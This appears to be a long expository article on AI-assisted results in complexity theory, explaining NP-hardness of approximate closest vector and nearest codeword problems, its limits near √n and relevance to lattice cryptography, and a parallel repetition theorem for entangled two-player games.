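Zhao Song submitted two preprints on 11 August 2026. The weaker one, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), raises the factors to n^(1/8−ε) for lattices and n^(1/4−ε) for codes, for any fixed ε > 0. It keeps Astra's encoding and tightens two estimates in the proof that a near target must come from a satisfying assignment. That proof sets aside the places where a candidate solution has more than about s^k nonzero entries. OpenAI used k = 4 and a finite field with about s^200 elements, but Song's estimates require only about s^10 elements for the same k. In general, the code has length about s^(4k+5) and the gap is about s^(k−1), so the exponent for codes approaches 1/4 as k grows.

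The stronger preprint reaches n^(1/2−ε) for lattices and n^(1−ε) for codes. Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, uses a different encoding, which starts by turning the formula into quadratic equations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x or y or z" is true exactly when (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = 0. A new variable u splits this into

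u = (1 − x)(1 − y) and u(1 − z) = 0,

and the equation x² = x forces x to be 0 or 1.

A linear code can only express linear equations, so the reduction treats each product, such as xy, as a separate unknown. The products from an actual assignment form a table of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. For x = 1 and y = 0, the multiplication table of 1, x and y has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). But the linear equations also have solutions that don't come from any assignment, and linear equations cannot force the table to have rank one.

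To deal with these, the reduction stores tables of this kind at many sample points and links them with further linear conditions. The proof then combines all the stored data into one large matrix. If that matrix has low rank, one can recover a satisfying assignment from it. If it has high rank, the solution must have many nonzero entries, which puts the target far from the code.

Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, gives the numbers for a streamlined version. A satisfying assignment needs at most (s + 1)² nonzero entries per sample point, while an unsatisfiable formula forces an average of at least 3κ/4, where κ is the rank that counts as high. We can set κ to any fixed power of s, but a larger κ lengthens the code. For large κ, the length grows roughly like κ^(1+1/r), where the whole number r controls the trade-off. The exponent for codes therefore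 approaches r/(r + 1), which is 0.8 for r = 4 and about 0.95 for r = 20.

The table compares particular choices, leaving out constants and logarithms. The papers measure the size s of the formula in slightly different ways.

| Reduction | Code length | Gap | Exponent for codes | Exponent for lattices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | s^401 | s² | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Song, weaker result, k = 4 | s^21 | s³ | 0.14 | 0.07 |
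| Song, weaker result, k = 100 | s^405 | s^99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Song, stronger result, r = 4 | s^42 | s^22 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Song, stronger result, r = 20 | s^842 | s^758 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Gao, r = 20 | s^464 | s^418 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Gao's paper is the best evidence that the stronger theorem is correct. It proves the theorem again with shorter codes, reaches the same limiting exponents, and extends the result from binary codes to codes over any fixed finite field. It also shows that Song's assumption that each quadratic equation has only a few terms is unnecessary. Song revised the stronger preprint on 26 August.

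It is less clear who first reached the exponent 1/2 − ε. Peikert credited it to someone posting as Mira, who had repeatedly prompted AI models for improvements, while the programme's notes link to Song's paper. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓ_p Norm with p>2*, credit improvements to both Liu and Song.

### The limit near √n

The exponent for lattices probably cannot reach 1/2, because at 1/2 there are short proofs both that a target is near the lattice and that it is far. A nearby lattice point proves that the target is near, but the proof that it is far is less obvious.

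In the two-dimensional example, 2x + y is 14 and 21 at the basis vectors (5, 4) and (7, 7), so every lattice point lies on one of the parallel lines where 2x + y is a multiple of 7. At the target (3, 3), 2x + y is 9, so the target is 2/√5, or about 0.89, from the nearest line. No lattice point can be closer than that, and the nearest one is at distance 1.

Banaszczyk's theorems show that, in n dimensions, proofs of this kind work when the far distance is about n times the near one. Aharonov and Regev lowered this factor to a constant times √n in 2005 by using many families of parallel planes at once. For the family above, cos(2π(2x + y)/7) equals 1 at every lattice point and −0.22 at the target. The proof that a target is far is a list of such families whose cosines have a small average at the target. The verifier also checks that the planes are not too closely spaced. This keeps the average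 high near every lattice point, so a target with a small average cannot be near the lattice.

Goldreich and Goldwasser had earlier found an interactive proof for a factor of about √(n/log n). The verifier secretly picks a random point close to either the lattice or a copy of it shifted to pass through the target, and asks a prover with unlimited computing power which of the two it chose. The prover can always tell if the target is far from the lattice, because the two regions do not overlap, but sometimes has to guess if the target is near, because they do.

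If CVP were NP-hard at Aharonov and Regev's factor, under a reduction like Song's, every problem in NP would have short proofs for the answer "no" as well as "yes". For example, every unsatisfiable 3SAT formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists write this as NP = coNP, and most believe it is false.

Together, the two theorems almost determine where NP-hardness ends. Aharonov and Regev's argument gives the factor 100√n. Gao (2026), in *Improving the Constant in the Aharonov–Regev Theorem*, reduced the constant to any number above 0.3676 by having the verifier also check derivatives of the average. The range between n^(1/2−ε) and about 0.37√n remains open, so approximating to within a factor such as √n divided by a power of log n could still be NP-hard.

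For codes, an algorithm limits how far hardness can extend. Alon, Panigrahy and Yekhanin found a polynomial-time method that approximates the nearest codeword within a factor of n/(c log n) for any fixed c. Song's hardness factor of n^(1−ε) therefore cannot rise to n/log n unless P = NP. No comparable algorithm is known for lattices at a factor of √n. The short proofs at that factor may be hard to find, and the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only factors nearly exponential in n.

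### What this means for lattice cryptography

Lattice-based encryption and signatures rely on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. The new theorems do not threaten these schemes, because an attacker cannot use a proof that a problem is hard. The theorems also do not prove the schemes secure, and Peikert describes the results as pure complexity theory.

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst inputs, in this case lattices built from formulas, whereas cryptographic keys are random. Cryptographers connect the two with worst-case to average-case reductions, which show that anyone able to break random keys could also approximate certain problems on every lattice. But the approximation is rough, within factors that Peikert puts at around n, n^1.5 or n². For n = 1,000, these are 1,000, about 32,000 and one million. NP-hardness stops short of √n, or about 32, and hardness at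 a small factor does not imply hardness at a larger one.

The security of these schemes therefore depends on an assumption about factors for which NP-hardness is unlikely but no fast algorithm is known. Peikert finds it mildly reassuring that NP-hardness now comes so close to the factors cryptography uses, but says this is a feeling, not a formal result.

Security also depends on how long an attack takes at a particular size, and these reductions give little information about that. In Song's construction with r = 4, a formula of size 10 would become a lattice of rank around 10⁴². *Mind the Gap?*, by Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, addresses running time directly. It proves that approximating CVP within some constant factor takes time exponential in n if 3SAT takes exponential time. This result also concerns the worst case, and the factor is much smaller than cryptography needs.

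Many cryptographic schemes rely on problems related to CVP, and hardness results for these have also advanced since August. One such problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, known as the shortest vector problem (SVP). Hair and Sahai adapted Astra's encoding to SVP and proved that approximating it within a fixed power of n is NP-hard, but only in ℓp norms with p greater than 2. For ordinary Euclidean distance, Wan's *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026) proves the result stated in its title.

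Another related problem, bounded distance decoding, is CVP with a promise that the target is close enough to one lattice point for the answer to be unique. Kudria and Luo (2026) proved in *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* that this problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions when the promised distance is any fixed fraction below half the length of the shortest vector. Earlier results for ordinary distance applied only above about 0.71 of that length, where the answer need not be unique. Learning with errors, the basis of many lattice schemes, is an average-case version of bounded distance decoding, so the new theorem does not cover the random instances those schemes use.

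## How 3SAT is turned into a closest vector problem

The reduction in the manuscript's seventh chapter turns a 3SAT formula into a lattice and a target point. The target is close to the lattice if some assignment satisfies the formula, and far from it otherwise. Most of the reduction comes before the lattice and concerns a system of linear equations whose unknowns are bits. A satisfying assignment gives a light solution to this system, meaning one with few 1s, and any sufficiently light solution gives a satisfying assignment.

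### How violations can cancel

A clause such as "x or y" is not a linear equation, but each of the three ways to satisfy it (true–false, false–true and true–true) can be given a whole-number weight. Linear equations can then require the weights to add up to 1 and to agree with the values of x and y in other clauses.

But in a lattice, weights can be negative. The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1 and give x the value 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and y the value 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. This solution makes x and y both false, which violates the clause, even though each option on the list satisfies it. It is also short, with a squared length of 3, compared with 1 for a genuine choice.

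According to OpenAI's walkthrough, cancellation was the common obstacle in the model's early attempts. For example, when the model added squared penalties for violated clauses, integer coefficients could cancel out the violations. Starting from a small gap and amplifying it did not work either. Combining k copies of an instance with gap 2 raises the gap to 2^k, but it also raises the dimension from n to n^k. A gap of n would need about log₂ n copies, and the dimension would then be about n^(log₂ n), which is not polynomial in n.

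The model then tried polynomials over a large prime field. It recorded their values at four points at a time, in tables that could contain negative entries. According to the walkthrough, this approach can be made to work, but the published proof is simpler. Its tables contain only 0s and 1s, and it uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

### From an assignment to a polynomial

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by any element except zero. The reduction uses a finite field of characteristic two, meaning that 1 + 1 = 0. The field has q = 2^e elements, each of which can be written as a string of e bits. The sum of two elements has a 1 wherever their strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. Adding an element to itself therefore gives zero, so addition and subtraction are the same.

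The field with eight elements is large enough for a toy example. If we number its elements from 0 to 7 in binary, then 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 2, because adding 1 flips the last bit.

For a formula with m variables, the reduction reserves one field element aᵢ, called an anchor, for each variable. Every assignment has exactly one polynomial Q of degree below m such that Q(aᵢ) is 1 if variable i is true and 0 if it is false. The reduction records the values of Q at the other q − m field elements, called the evaluation points. Two different polynomials of degree below m agree at fewer than m points, so changing even one variable changes almost all the recorded values.

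For example, the single clause "x or y" has anchor 0 for x and anchor 1 for y. The evaluation points are 2 to 7. If x is true and y is false, then Q(0) = 1 and Q(1) = 0, so Q(X) = X + 1. Its values at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 6.

### Tables of bits

The global table records these values in bits, with a row for each evaluation point and a column for each field element. Each row has a single 1, in the column for Q's value at that point. In the toy example, row 2 has its 1 in column 3 and row 3 has its 1 in column 2.

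Each clause also has tables of the same size, one for each setting of its variables that satisfies it, so a clause with three variables has seven. For a satisfying assignment, the table that matches the assignment is a copy of the global table, and the clause's other tables contain only 0s. The toy clause has three tables, so with the global table there are 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 bits. The intended solution has twelve 1s, six in the global table and six in its copy.

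The reduction treats all these bits as unknowns and imposes four groups of equations:

- Each row of the global table has an odd number of 1s.
- The tables of each clause add up to the global table, modulo 2, in every position.
- The ordinary moments of every table follow low-degree polynomials.
- The shifted moments of every clause table follow low-degree polynomials.

The j-th moment of a row is the sum of the j-th powers of the field elements whose columns contain a 1. In the intended solution, row p of the global table has a single 1, in the column for Q(p), so its j-th moment is Q(p)^j. For every j from 0 up to a limit T, the equations require the j-th moments of each table to agree, at all evaluation points, with some polynomial of degree at most mj.

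These conditions are linear because the bits are the only unknowns and the powers that multiply them are fixed field elements. Requiring values to follow a low-degree polynomial is also a linear condition. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, the values of f at 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line exactly when f(1) − 2f(2) + f(3) = 0.

The shifted moments tie each clause table to the truth values it stands for. Suppose a table assigns the bit βᵢ to variable i. If Q(aᵢ) = βᵢ, then X − aᵢ divides Q(X) − βᵢ, and the quotient

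(Q(X) − βᵢ)/(X − aᵢ)

is a polynomial of degree one lower than Q, unless it is zero. If Q(aᵢ) has the wrong value, the quotient has a pole at aᵢ, which means that its denominator vanishes there and its numerator does not. The equations therefore replace each column value w in row p by (w − βᵢ)/(p − aᵢ), and require the j-th moments of these new values to follow a polynomial of degree at most (m − 1)j. The denominator is never zero, because the anchors are not evaluation points.

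In the toy example, the table for "x true, y false" contains the values of X + 1. The quotient for x is (X + 1 − 1)/X = 1. The quotient for y is (X + 1)/(X − 1) = 1, because plus and minus are the same here. Both quotients are polynomials, as required.

A satisfying assignment of a formula with ℓ clauses gives a solution with (ℓ + 1)(q − m) 1s, because each of the q − m evaluation points has a 1 in the global table and a 1 in one table for each clause.

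### A false solution

A cancellation like the one with weights 1, 1 and −1 can also occur in these tables, which is why the equations use many moments. The false solution below represents the assignment in which x and y are both false.

| Table | Columns with a 1 in row p, intended solution (x true, y false) | Columns with a 1 in row p, false solution (both false) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | p + 1 | 0 |
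| x true, y false | p + 1 | p + 1 |
| x false, y true | none | p |
| Both true | none | 0, p and p + 1 |

In the false solution, columns p and p + 1 each occur in two clause tables and cancel modulo 2. Only column 0 remains, which matches the global table. The first two clause tables contain genuine polynomials for the truth values they represent, so they pass every test.

The last table should fail, because the polynomial 0 does not equal 1 at either anchor. Its shifted values for x are 1/X, 1 + 1/X and 1. They add up to 0, so the first moment passes. Their squares also add up to 0, because (u + v)² = u² + v² when 1 + 1 = 0. But their cubes add up to 1/X + 1/X².

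No polynomial g of degree at most 3 takes these values at all six evaluation points. If one did, X²g(X) + X + 1 would have degree at most 5 and six zeros, so it would be zero everywhere. But it equals 1 at X = 0. The third shifted moment therefore rules out the false solution.

Without this moment, the reduction would fail on an unsatisfiable formula. For example, adding the clauses "not x" and "not y" gives three clauses that no assignment can satisfy together. The false solution extends to the new clauses and has eight 1s per evaluation point. An intended solution for three clauses would have four, so the gap would be at most 2. Larger sets of values can cancel in more moments, and the general proof has to show that a light solution cannot cancel in all of them.

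### Recovering roots from a light solution

The proof of the converse starts from any solution with at most 4n^(1/200) times as many 1s as an intended solution, where n is the total number of bits in the tables and later becomes the lattice's rank. A row of such a solution may have several 1s or none.

Let N be the size of the formula, which OpenAI defines as 100 plus its length in symbols, its number of variables and its number of clauses. The allowed number of 1s is at most about 4N³ per evaluation point. Even if all of them were in one table, fewer than one row in twenty could have more than N⁴ of them. The proof sets these crowded rows aside separately for each table, because keeping only the rows that are uncrowded in every table would multiply the loss by the number of tables.

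The next step is to recover the columns containing 1s from the moments. Ordinary numbers show how this works. Suppose a row contains two unknown values, and its moments are 2, 7, 29 and 133 (the number of values and the sums of their first, second and third powers). The two values are the roots of some polynomial Y² + c₁Y + c₀. Any such root satisfies Y² + c₁Y + c₀ = 0, and also Y³ + c₁Y² + c₀Y = 0. Adding each equation over the two values gives

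29 + 7c₁ + 2c₀ = 0 and 133 + 29c₁ + 7c₀ = 0.

The solution is c₁ = −7 and c₀ = 10, and Y² − 7Y + 10 has the roots 2 and 5.

The coefficients in the two equations form the matrix with rows (2, 7) and (7, 29). It is a Hankel matrix, in which each entry depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers. Its determinant is 9, the square of 5 − 2. In general, the determinant is the product of the squared differences between the values, so it is nonzero when the values are distinct. The technique is old for a single row. Hair and Sahai call it Prony's method, and OpenAI cites Massey's 1969 work on decoding.

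The new step is to do this for all rows at once. Each moment is given by a polynomial in X, so we can solve the same equations with X left as a variable. Let h be the largest number of 1s in any of the remaining rows of a table. The determinant of the h × h Hankel matrix is a polynomial in X that is nonzero at rows with exactly h 1s and zero at rows with fewer. Its degree is at most mh(h − 1), which is below N⁹, so at most N⁹ of the remaining rows have fewer than h 1s, in a table of about N^200 rows.

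Solving the equations gives a polynomial G(Y) whose coefficients are rational functions of X, that is, quotients of polynomials. Substituting a row with h 1s for X turns G into the polynomial whose roots are the columns containing those 1s. The roots α₁, …, α_h of G are therefore functions of X that describe the whole table, and for every j up to T the j-th moment is

α₁^j + α₂^j + … + α_h^j.

Proving this for all j takes many evaluation points, because a polynomial identity is guaranteed to hold everywhere only if it holds at more points than its degree.

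For the last table of the false solution, the roots are 0, X and X + 1. In general, the roots need not be polynomials or even rational functions. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, Y² − X has the roots √X and −√X. The proof therefore works in a larger field that contains the roots of all the tables.

### One root for every clause

Every row of the global table has an odd number of 1s, so its zeroth moment is 1. The zeroth moment equals the number of roots, modulo 2, so the table has an odd number of roots and therefore at least one. Without this parity condition, setting every bit to 0 would satisfy all the equations.

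Hair and Sahai could not use this condition when they adapted the construction to the shortest vector problem, which has no target point. Their tables contain elements of a large prime field, so the entries of a row can cancel even in the zeroth moment. They proved instead that, if the formula is unsatisfiable, a light nonzero solution must have many nonzero entries in every row it uses.

Each clause's bit tables add up to the global table modulo 2. So for every j up to T, the j-th powers of all the roots in the clause's tables and the global table together add up to zero. Let W be the set of roots that occur an odd number of times. Roots that occur an even number of times cancel, so the j-th powers of the elements of W also add up to zero.

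If W were not empty, we could choose a polynomial that is 1 at one element of W and 0 at the others. W has at most 9N⁴ elements, and the polynomial's degree is smaller than that number, so it is well below T. The polynomial's values over W sum to 1. But this sum is also a combination of power sums that are all zero, so it must be 0, a contradiction. W must therefore be empty, and every root of the global table also occurs in at least one table of each clause.

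The shifted moments now show which truth values such a root stands for. Take a clause table that assigns the bit βᵢ to variable i, and for each root α of the table let

y = (α − βᵢ)/(X − aᵢ).

The sums of the j-th powers of these quotients are polynomials for every j up to T, so they have no pole at aᵢ. If one of the quotients has a pole there, that pole must cancel in each of these sums. The false solution shows that this can happen for a few moments. But the order of the pole grows with j, and h quotients can cancel only to a limited extent.

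The proof uses valuations, which measure how strongly a function vanishes or blows up at a point. The valuation of (X − a)³ at a is 3, and that of 1/(X − a) is −1. Roots that are not rational functions can have fractional valuations. For example, a function whose square is X − a has valuation 1/2 at a.

A table has h roots, with h at most N⁴, and any pole in one of its quotients has order at least 1/h. From h consecutive power sums, one can solve for the corresponding power of each quotient. Solving can introduce poles, but only of order up to about 4N^17. If a quotient had a pole, raising it to a power of about 4N^21 would give a pole of higher order than that, even if the original order were only 1/h. The equations include moments up to N^30, so they cover this power and rule out the pole. So α − βᵢ vanishes at aᵢ to order at least 1.

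Let α be a root of the global table. For each clause, α occurs in one of the clause's tables, and that table represents truth values that satisfy the clause. If two clauses gave different values to variable i, then α − 0 and α − 1 would both vanish at aᵢ, and so would their difference, which is impossible because the difference is 1. The truth values therefore agree wherever clauses share a variable, and together they form an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

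The value of a root can depend on which branch of the function we follow. For example, a solution of Y² + Y = X can equal either 0 or 1 at X = 0. In the proof, we therefore fix one branch at each anchor by choosing one valuation, and use that branch for every clause that contains the variable.

### From bits to a lattice

The equations have the form Hx = b, where x lists all the table bits, H is a matrix of bits and the arithmetic is modulo 2. Gaussian elimination (solving equations by eliminating unknowns) quickly finds a solution u if one exists. If none exists, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the reduction outputs a fixed lattice and a target far from it. Finding u does not show that the formula is satisfiable, because u may have many 1s. The hard part is finding a light solution, meaning one with few 1s, which is the nearest codeword problem in another form.

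The lattice consists of all integer vectors z for which every coordinate of Hz is even, and u is the target. For example, suppose the only equation is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 modulo 2. The lattice then consists of the integer vectors whose coordinates have an even sum. One basis is (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). If elimination returns u = (1, 1, 1), a nearest lattice point is (1, 1, 0), at distance 1. The difference is (0, 0, 1), which solves the equation with a single 1.

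By the relation between codes and lattices from the previous section, the squared distance from the target u to the lattice equals the number of 1s in the lightest solution of Hx = b. To prove this, we subtract any lattice point from u and replace each even coordinate by 0 and each odd coordinate by 1, which gives a solution of Hx = b. Every odd coordinate adds at least 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distance is at least the number of 1s in the lightest solution. Conversely, for any solution x, the vector u − x is a lattice point whose squared distance from u is exactly the number of 1s in x, so the lightest solution attains this bound.

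Let R be the number of 1s in an intended solution. The squared distance is at most R if the formula is satisfiable and more than 4n^(1/200)R if it is not. The distance itself is therefore at most √R in the first case and more than 2n^(1/400)√R in the second. The factor of 2 leaves room to round √R up to a whole number when stating the distance.

### How large the lattice is

| Quantity | Size in the manuscript |
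|---|---|
| Most 1s allowed in a row before the proof sets it aside | N⁴ |
| Highest moment, T | N^30 |
| Field size, q | at least N^200 and below 2N^200 |
| Bits in all the tables, n | at most 40N^401 |

There are fewer than 9N tables, each with fewer than q rows and exactly q columns, which gives the bound on n. The matrix H has at most on the order of N^802 entries. These sizes, and the time needed to write down the equations and the lattice, are all bounded by fixed powers of N, which is enough for a proof of NP-hardness.

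However, nobody could run the reduction. N is above 100 for every formula, so even the shortest formula gives a lattice of rank above 10^800. The factor n^(1/400) is then only about 100.

The exponent is as small as 1/400 mainly because the manuscript uses a field of N^200 elements, when somewhat more than 4N^39 would be enough. A field of about N^40 elements would satisfy the same inequalities and reduce n to about N^81. The gap for codes would still be about N², so the factor would be n^(2/81) for codes and n^(1/81) for lattices, with no other change to the proof. The number of moments is also larger than necessary. Song's weaker preprint, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, considers all the strongest poles in a table together instead of one at a time. With this argument, moments up to about N⁹ are enough if the limit on 1s in a row stays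 near N⁴.

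## Repeating a quantum game in parallel

The manuscript's sixth chapter is about two players who answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. It proves that if their best chance of winning a game is below 1, their chance of winning n copies at once shrinks exponentially with n, even when they share quantum entanglement.

### One game

The referee draws a pair of questions (x, y) from a fixed probability distribution and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Alice replies with a and Bob with b. They win or lose together, depending on whether x, y, a and b satisfy a rule that both players know in advance.

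In the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, each player receives an independent random bit as a question and answers with a bit. The players win by giving different answers if both questions are 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

If both players always answer 0, they win three times out of four. No fixed plan wins for all four pairs of questions. Alice's answer to 0 would have to match Bob's answers to both 0 and 1, so Bob's two answers would be the same. But Alice's answer to 1 would have to match Bob's answer to 0 and differ from his answer to 1, which is then impossible. Shared random numbers only let the players switch between fixed plans, so the classical value, the highest winning probability without entanglement, is 0.75.

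Entanglement raises the players' chance of winning. Suppose they share two photons whose polarisation measurements agree with probability cos²θ when the measuring angles differ by θ. Alice measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1. Bob measures at 22.5° for question 0 and at −22.5° for question 1. The angles differ by 22.5° for three of the question pairs, so the answers agree with probability 0.854. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the answers disagree with probability 0.854. Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no entangled strategy does better, so the entangled value ω* of CHSH is cos²(π/8), or about 0.854.

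In general, ω* is the least upper bound on the winning probability over shared states of any finite size. For some games, the players can get as close to ω* as they like but cannot reach it.

### Winning two games at once

In the n-fold repetition, the referee draws n independent pairs of questions and sends each player their n questions together. The players must win every copy. They can play each copy separately, so their best chance of winning is at least the single-game value to the power n. They can sometimes do better, because each answer may depend on all the questions that player has received.

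Without entanglement, players who treat two copies of CHSH separately can win both with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. They can do better if each player considers both of their questions before answering. If both of Alice's questions are 1, she answers 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second. If both of Bob's are 1, he answers 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second. A player whose questions are not both 1 answers 0 in both copies. This strategy wins both copies for 10 of the 16 equally likely combinations of questions, a probability of 0.625.

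With entanglement, CHSH offers no such advantage. Cleve, Slofstra, Unger and Upadhyay proved that the entangled value of repeated CHSH is exactly the product of the individual games' entangled values, which is 0.729 for two copies.

Other games behave differently even with entanglement. In one game with one-bit answers, the question pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely. Each player scores 1 if their question or answer is 1, and 0 otherwise. The players win if their scores differ. A player who receives a 1 scores 1 whatever they answer, so only the answers to question 0 matter. Each player therefore needs only one measurement, and entanglement gives no advantage over shared randomness. To win on all three pairs, both players would have to answer 0 to question 0, but then their scores on (0, 0) would be equal. That strategy still wins on the other two pairs, so the value is 2/3.

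The value for two copies is also 2/3. To reach it, a player who receives two 0s answers 0 to both, and a player who receives one 0 answers 1 to it. The players win both copies when exactly one player has two 0s, which happens in six of the nine cases, and lose both copies in the other three.

If ε = 1 − ω*, the players lose each copy with probability at least ε, so they lose at least εn of the n copies on average. But if they tend to lose many copies at once, they may still win all n copies quite often. A theorem on parallel repetition has to limit how much a strategy can bunch its losses in this way.

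### Why complexity theorists want exponential decay

Such games model a verifier who checks a claim by questioning two powerful but untrusted provers. If the claim is false, the provers may still pass with probability up to, for example, 0.99. Playing 1,000 copies one after another would cut this to about 0.00004 but take 1,000 rounds of questions. Parallel repetition takes one round, and because the error decays exponentially, a modest number of copies is enough to make it tiny. For classical games, this way of reducing error led to many proofs that approximate answers are hard to compute.

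### The record before August 2026

Ran Raz proved in 1995 that the classical value of every finite game with value below 1 decays exponentially. Thomas Holenstein later gave a simpler proof with the bound

exp(−Ω(ε³n / (1 + log(|A||B|)))),

where ε is one minus the classical value and |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers for Alice and Bob. Raz also found a game that rules out replacing ε³ with ε in general.

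In 2004, Cleve, Høyer, Toner and Watrous noted that the question was open for entangled players. Over the next decade or so, researchers proved exponential decay for several classes of games.

| Class | Condition | Published |
|---|---|---|
| XOR games | Answers are bits, and only whether they agree matters | 2008 |
| Unique games | Each answer has exactly one winning partner | 2010 |
| Free games | The two questions are independent | 2014 |
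| Full support | Every pair of questions can occur | 2014 |
| Projection games | One player's answer fixes the other's winning answer | 2015 |

CHSH belongs to all five classes. The tools for one class often helped with later ones. *A parallel repetition theorem for entangled projection games*, by Dinur, Steurer and Vidick, covers the last class, and the August proof uses a method from that paper for preparing shared quantum states.

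For arbitrary games, the best result was polynomial decay. Yuen's *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* (2016) proved that the value of a game repeated n times is at most a constant times log n / n^(1/4), where the constant depends on the game. This was the first proof that the value approaches zero. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen proved an exponential bound in 2017 for "anchored" games, in which the referee sometimes replaces a player's question with a blank and lets the players win whenever at least one question is blank.

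*How the Ideas Came Together* explains why an arbitrary game can't be reduced to one with full support by having the referee send other pairs of questions with a small probability h. Returning to the original game lowers the decay rate by ln(1/(1 − h)) per copy. The known rate for the altered game also shrinks as h does, so there may be no decay left.

### The theorem

OpenAI proved that there is a constant c > 0, the same for all games, such that every finite two-player, one-round game with ω* = 1 − ε < 1 satisfies

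ω*(n copies) ≤ exp(−c · ε¹³ · n / (ε + log(|A||B|)))

for every n ≥ 1. The logarithm is natural. The rate does not depend on the number of questions, on their distribution or on how much entanglement the players share.

For CHSH, ε is 0.1464 and log(|A||B|) is ln 4 = 1.386. The number multiplying cn is therefore

0.1464¹³ / 1.533 ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹².

The constant c is also tiny, at most about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵ by the manuscript's formulas. For CHSH, the bound therefore does not fall to 1/2 until n is about 5 × 10³⁵, whereas the true value, 0.854ⁿ, is below 1/2 at n = 5.

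So the theorem gives no useful number for CHSH, where the exact answer was already known. It matters because it shows that the decay is exponential for every game. Once an exponential bound has reached 1/1,000, doubling n lowers it to 1/1,000,000. With a bound that falls like 1/n^(1/4), the same improvement takes 10¹² times as many copies.

### Winning some of the copies first

The proof is by contradiction. It starts from a strategy that wins all n copies more often than the theorem allows and turns it into a strategy for a single copy that wins with probability above ω*, which is impossible.

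The first step finds a small set D of copies such that players who have won all of them are very likely to win a randomly chosen other copy. We build D one copy at a time. If the chance of winning each remaining copy, given wins in all of D, averages below 0.9, then some copy has a chance below 0.9, and we add it to D. Each addition multiplies the probability p of winning all of D by less than 0.9. But p cannot fall below the probability of winning all n copies. If that probability is 1/1,000, the process stops after at most 65 additions. The proof uses 1 − ε/4 in place of 0.9.

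In a single game, the players have to directly create the situation that winning D would have left them in, because they cannot wait for that win to happen. Winning D changes which questions are likely in the other copies. It also changes the shared state in a way that depends on both players' questions and on a history of earlier questions and answers, which the referee does not supply.

The proof measures the size of these changes by the information cost per remaining copy,

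η = (ln(1/p) + |D| ln(|A||B|)) / (n − |D|).

The first term accounts for the win and the second for recording the answers in D. For n = 10,000, |D| = 65, p = 1/1,000 and one-bit answers, η is (6.9 + 90.1)/9,935, or about 0.0098. When p is exponentially small in n, η stays small if the exponent is a small enough fraction of n.

### Why the players' states may not match

A quantum measurement assigns each outcome a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. To find the state after an outcome, one usually applies the square root of that outcome's matrix to the current state and rescales the result to length 1. The squared length before rescaling is the probability of the outcome.

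For the recorded answers in D, Alice has a matrix H that depends on her question x in the extra copy, and Bob has a matrix K that depends on his question y. The ideal state for the extra copy uses both matrices. Alice does not know K, so she has to replace it with its average over the questions Bob might have received, and Bob has to do the same with H. The players can prepare a suitable state only if the two resulting descriptions of the state are close to the ideal state and therefore to each other.

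It is not enough for each player's half of the state to look right. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, gives a two-qubit example based on earlier work by Chailloux and Scarpa. For question bits x and y, the shared state is

(|00⟩ + (−1)^(xy) |11⟩)/√2.

Each player's qubit, taken alone, is completely random for every pair of questions. But the sign is negative exactly when both questions are 1. If the players could prepare this state from their own questions, suitable measurements would let them win CHSH every time, which is impossible because quantum players can win with probability at most 0.854.

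The signs in the example cannot be written as products of a sign from Alice that depends only on x and a sign from Bob that depends only on y. If they could, each contribution would appear twice in the product over the four question pairs, making that product +1, but it is −1. The walkthrough describes the same obstruction for general states, with matrices in place of signs.

The other difficulty is that a win in D is rare. Earlier estimates compared the states before conditioning on the win and then divided the error by p, which makes it 1,000 times larger if p is 1/1,000. Averaging over the n copies can offset this only while p is larger than some power of 1/n, so this kind of argument gives polynomial decay. Exponential decay requires an error that grows with ln(1/p), which is only 6.9 when p is 1/1,000.

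### Revealing one question at a time

The new proof shows that each player's description is close to the ideal state on average. It first fixes a history containing the questions and answers in D and at least one of the two questions in every other copy except the extra one. Alice's hidden questions are then independent of Bob's.

With Alice's matrix fixed, Bob's hidden questions are now revealed one by one in random order. After each step, the best prediction of Bob's matrix is its average over the questions that are still hidden. Revealing y changes this prediction from the average that Alice uses to the matrix in the ideal state, so the error in Alice's description is exactly this change.

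A single step can change the state a lot, but the proof only has to bound the total change over all N steps. The extra copy is equally likely to be at any of these steps, so the average error is the total change divided by N.

For ordinary numbers, a drop in entropy bounds the squared change in the square root, but such a bound is harder to prove for matrices that do not commute. The walkthrough's attempt lost a factor of about ln(1/λ), where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue. This factor has no upper limit, because the players may share arbitrarily large states and λ can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero.

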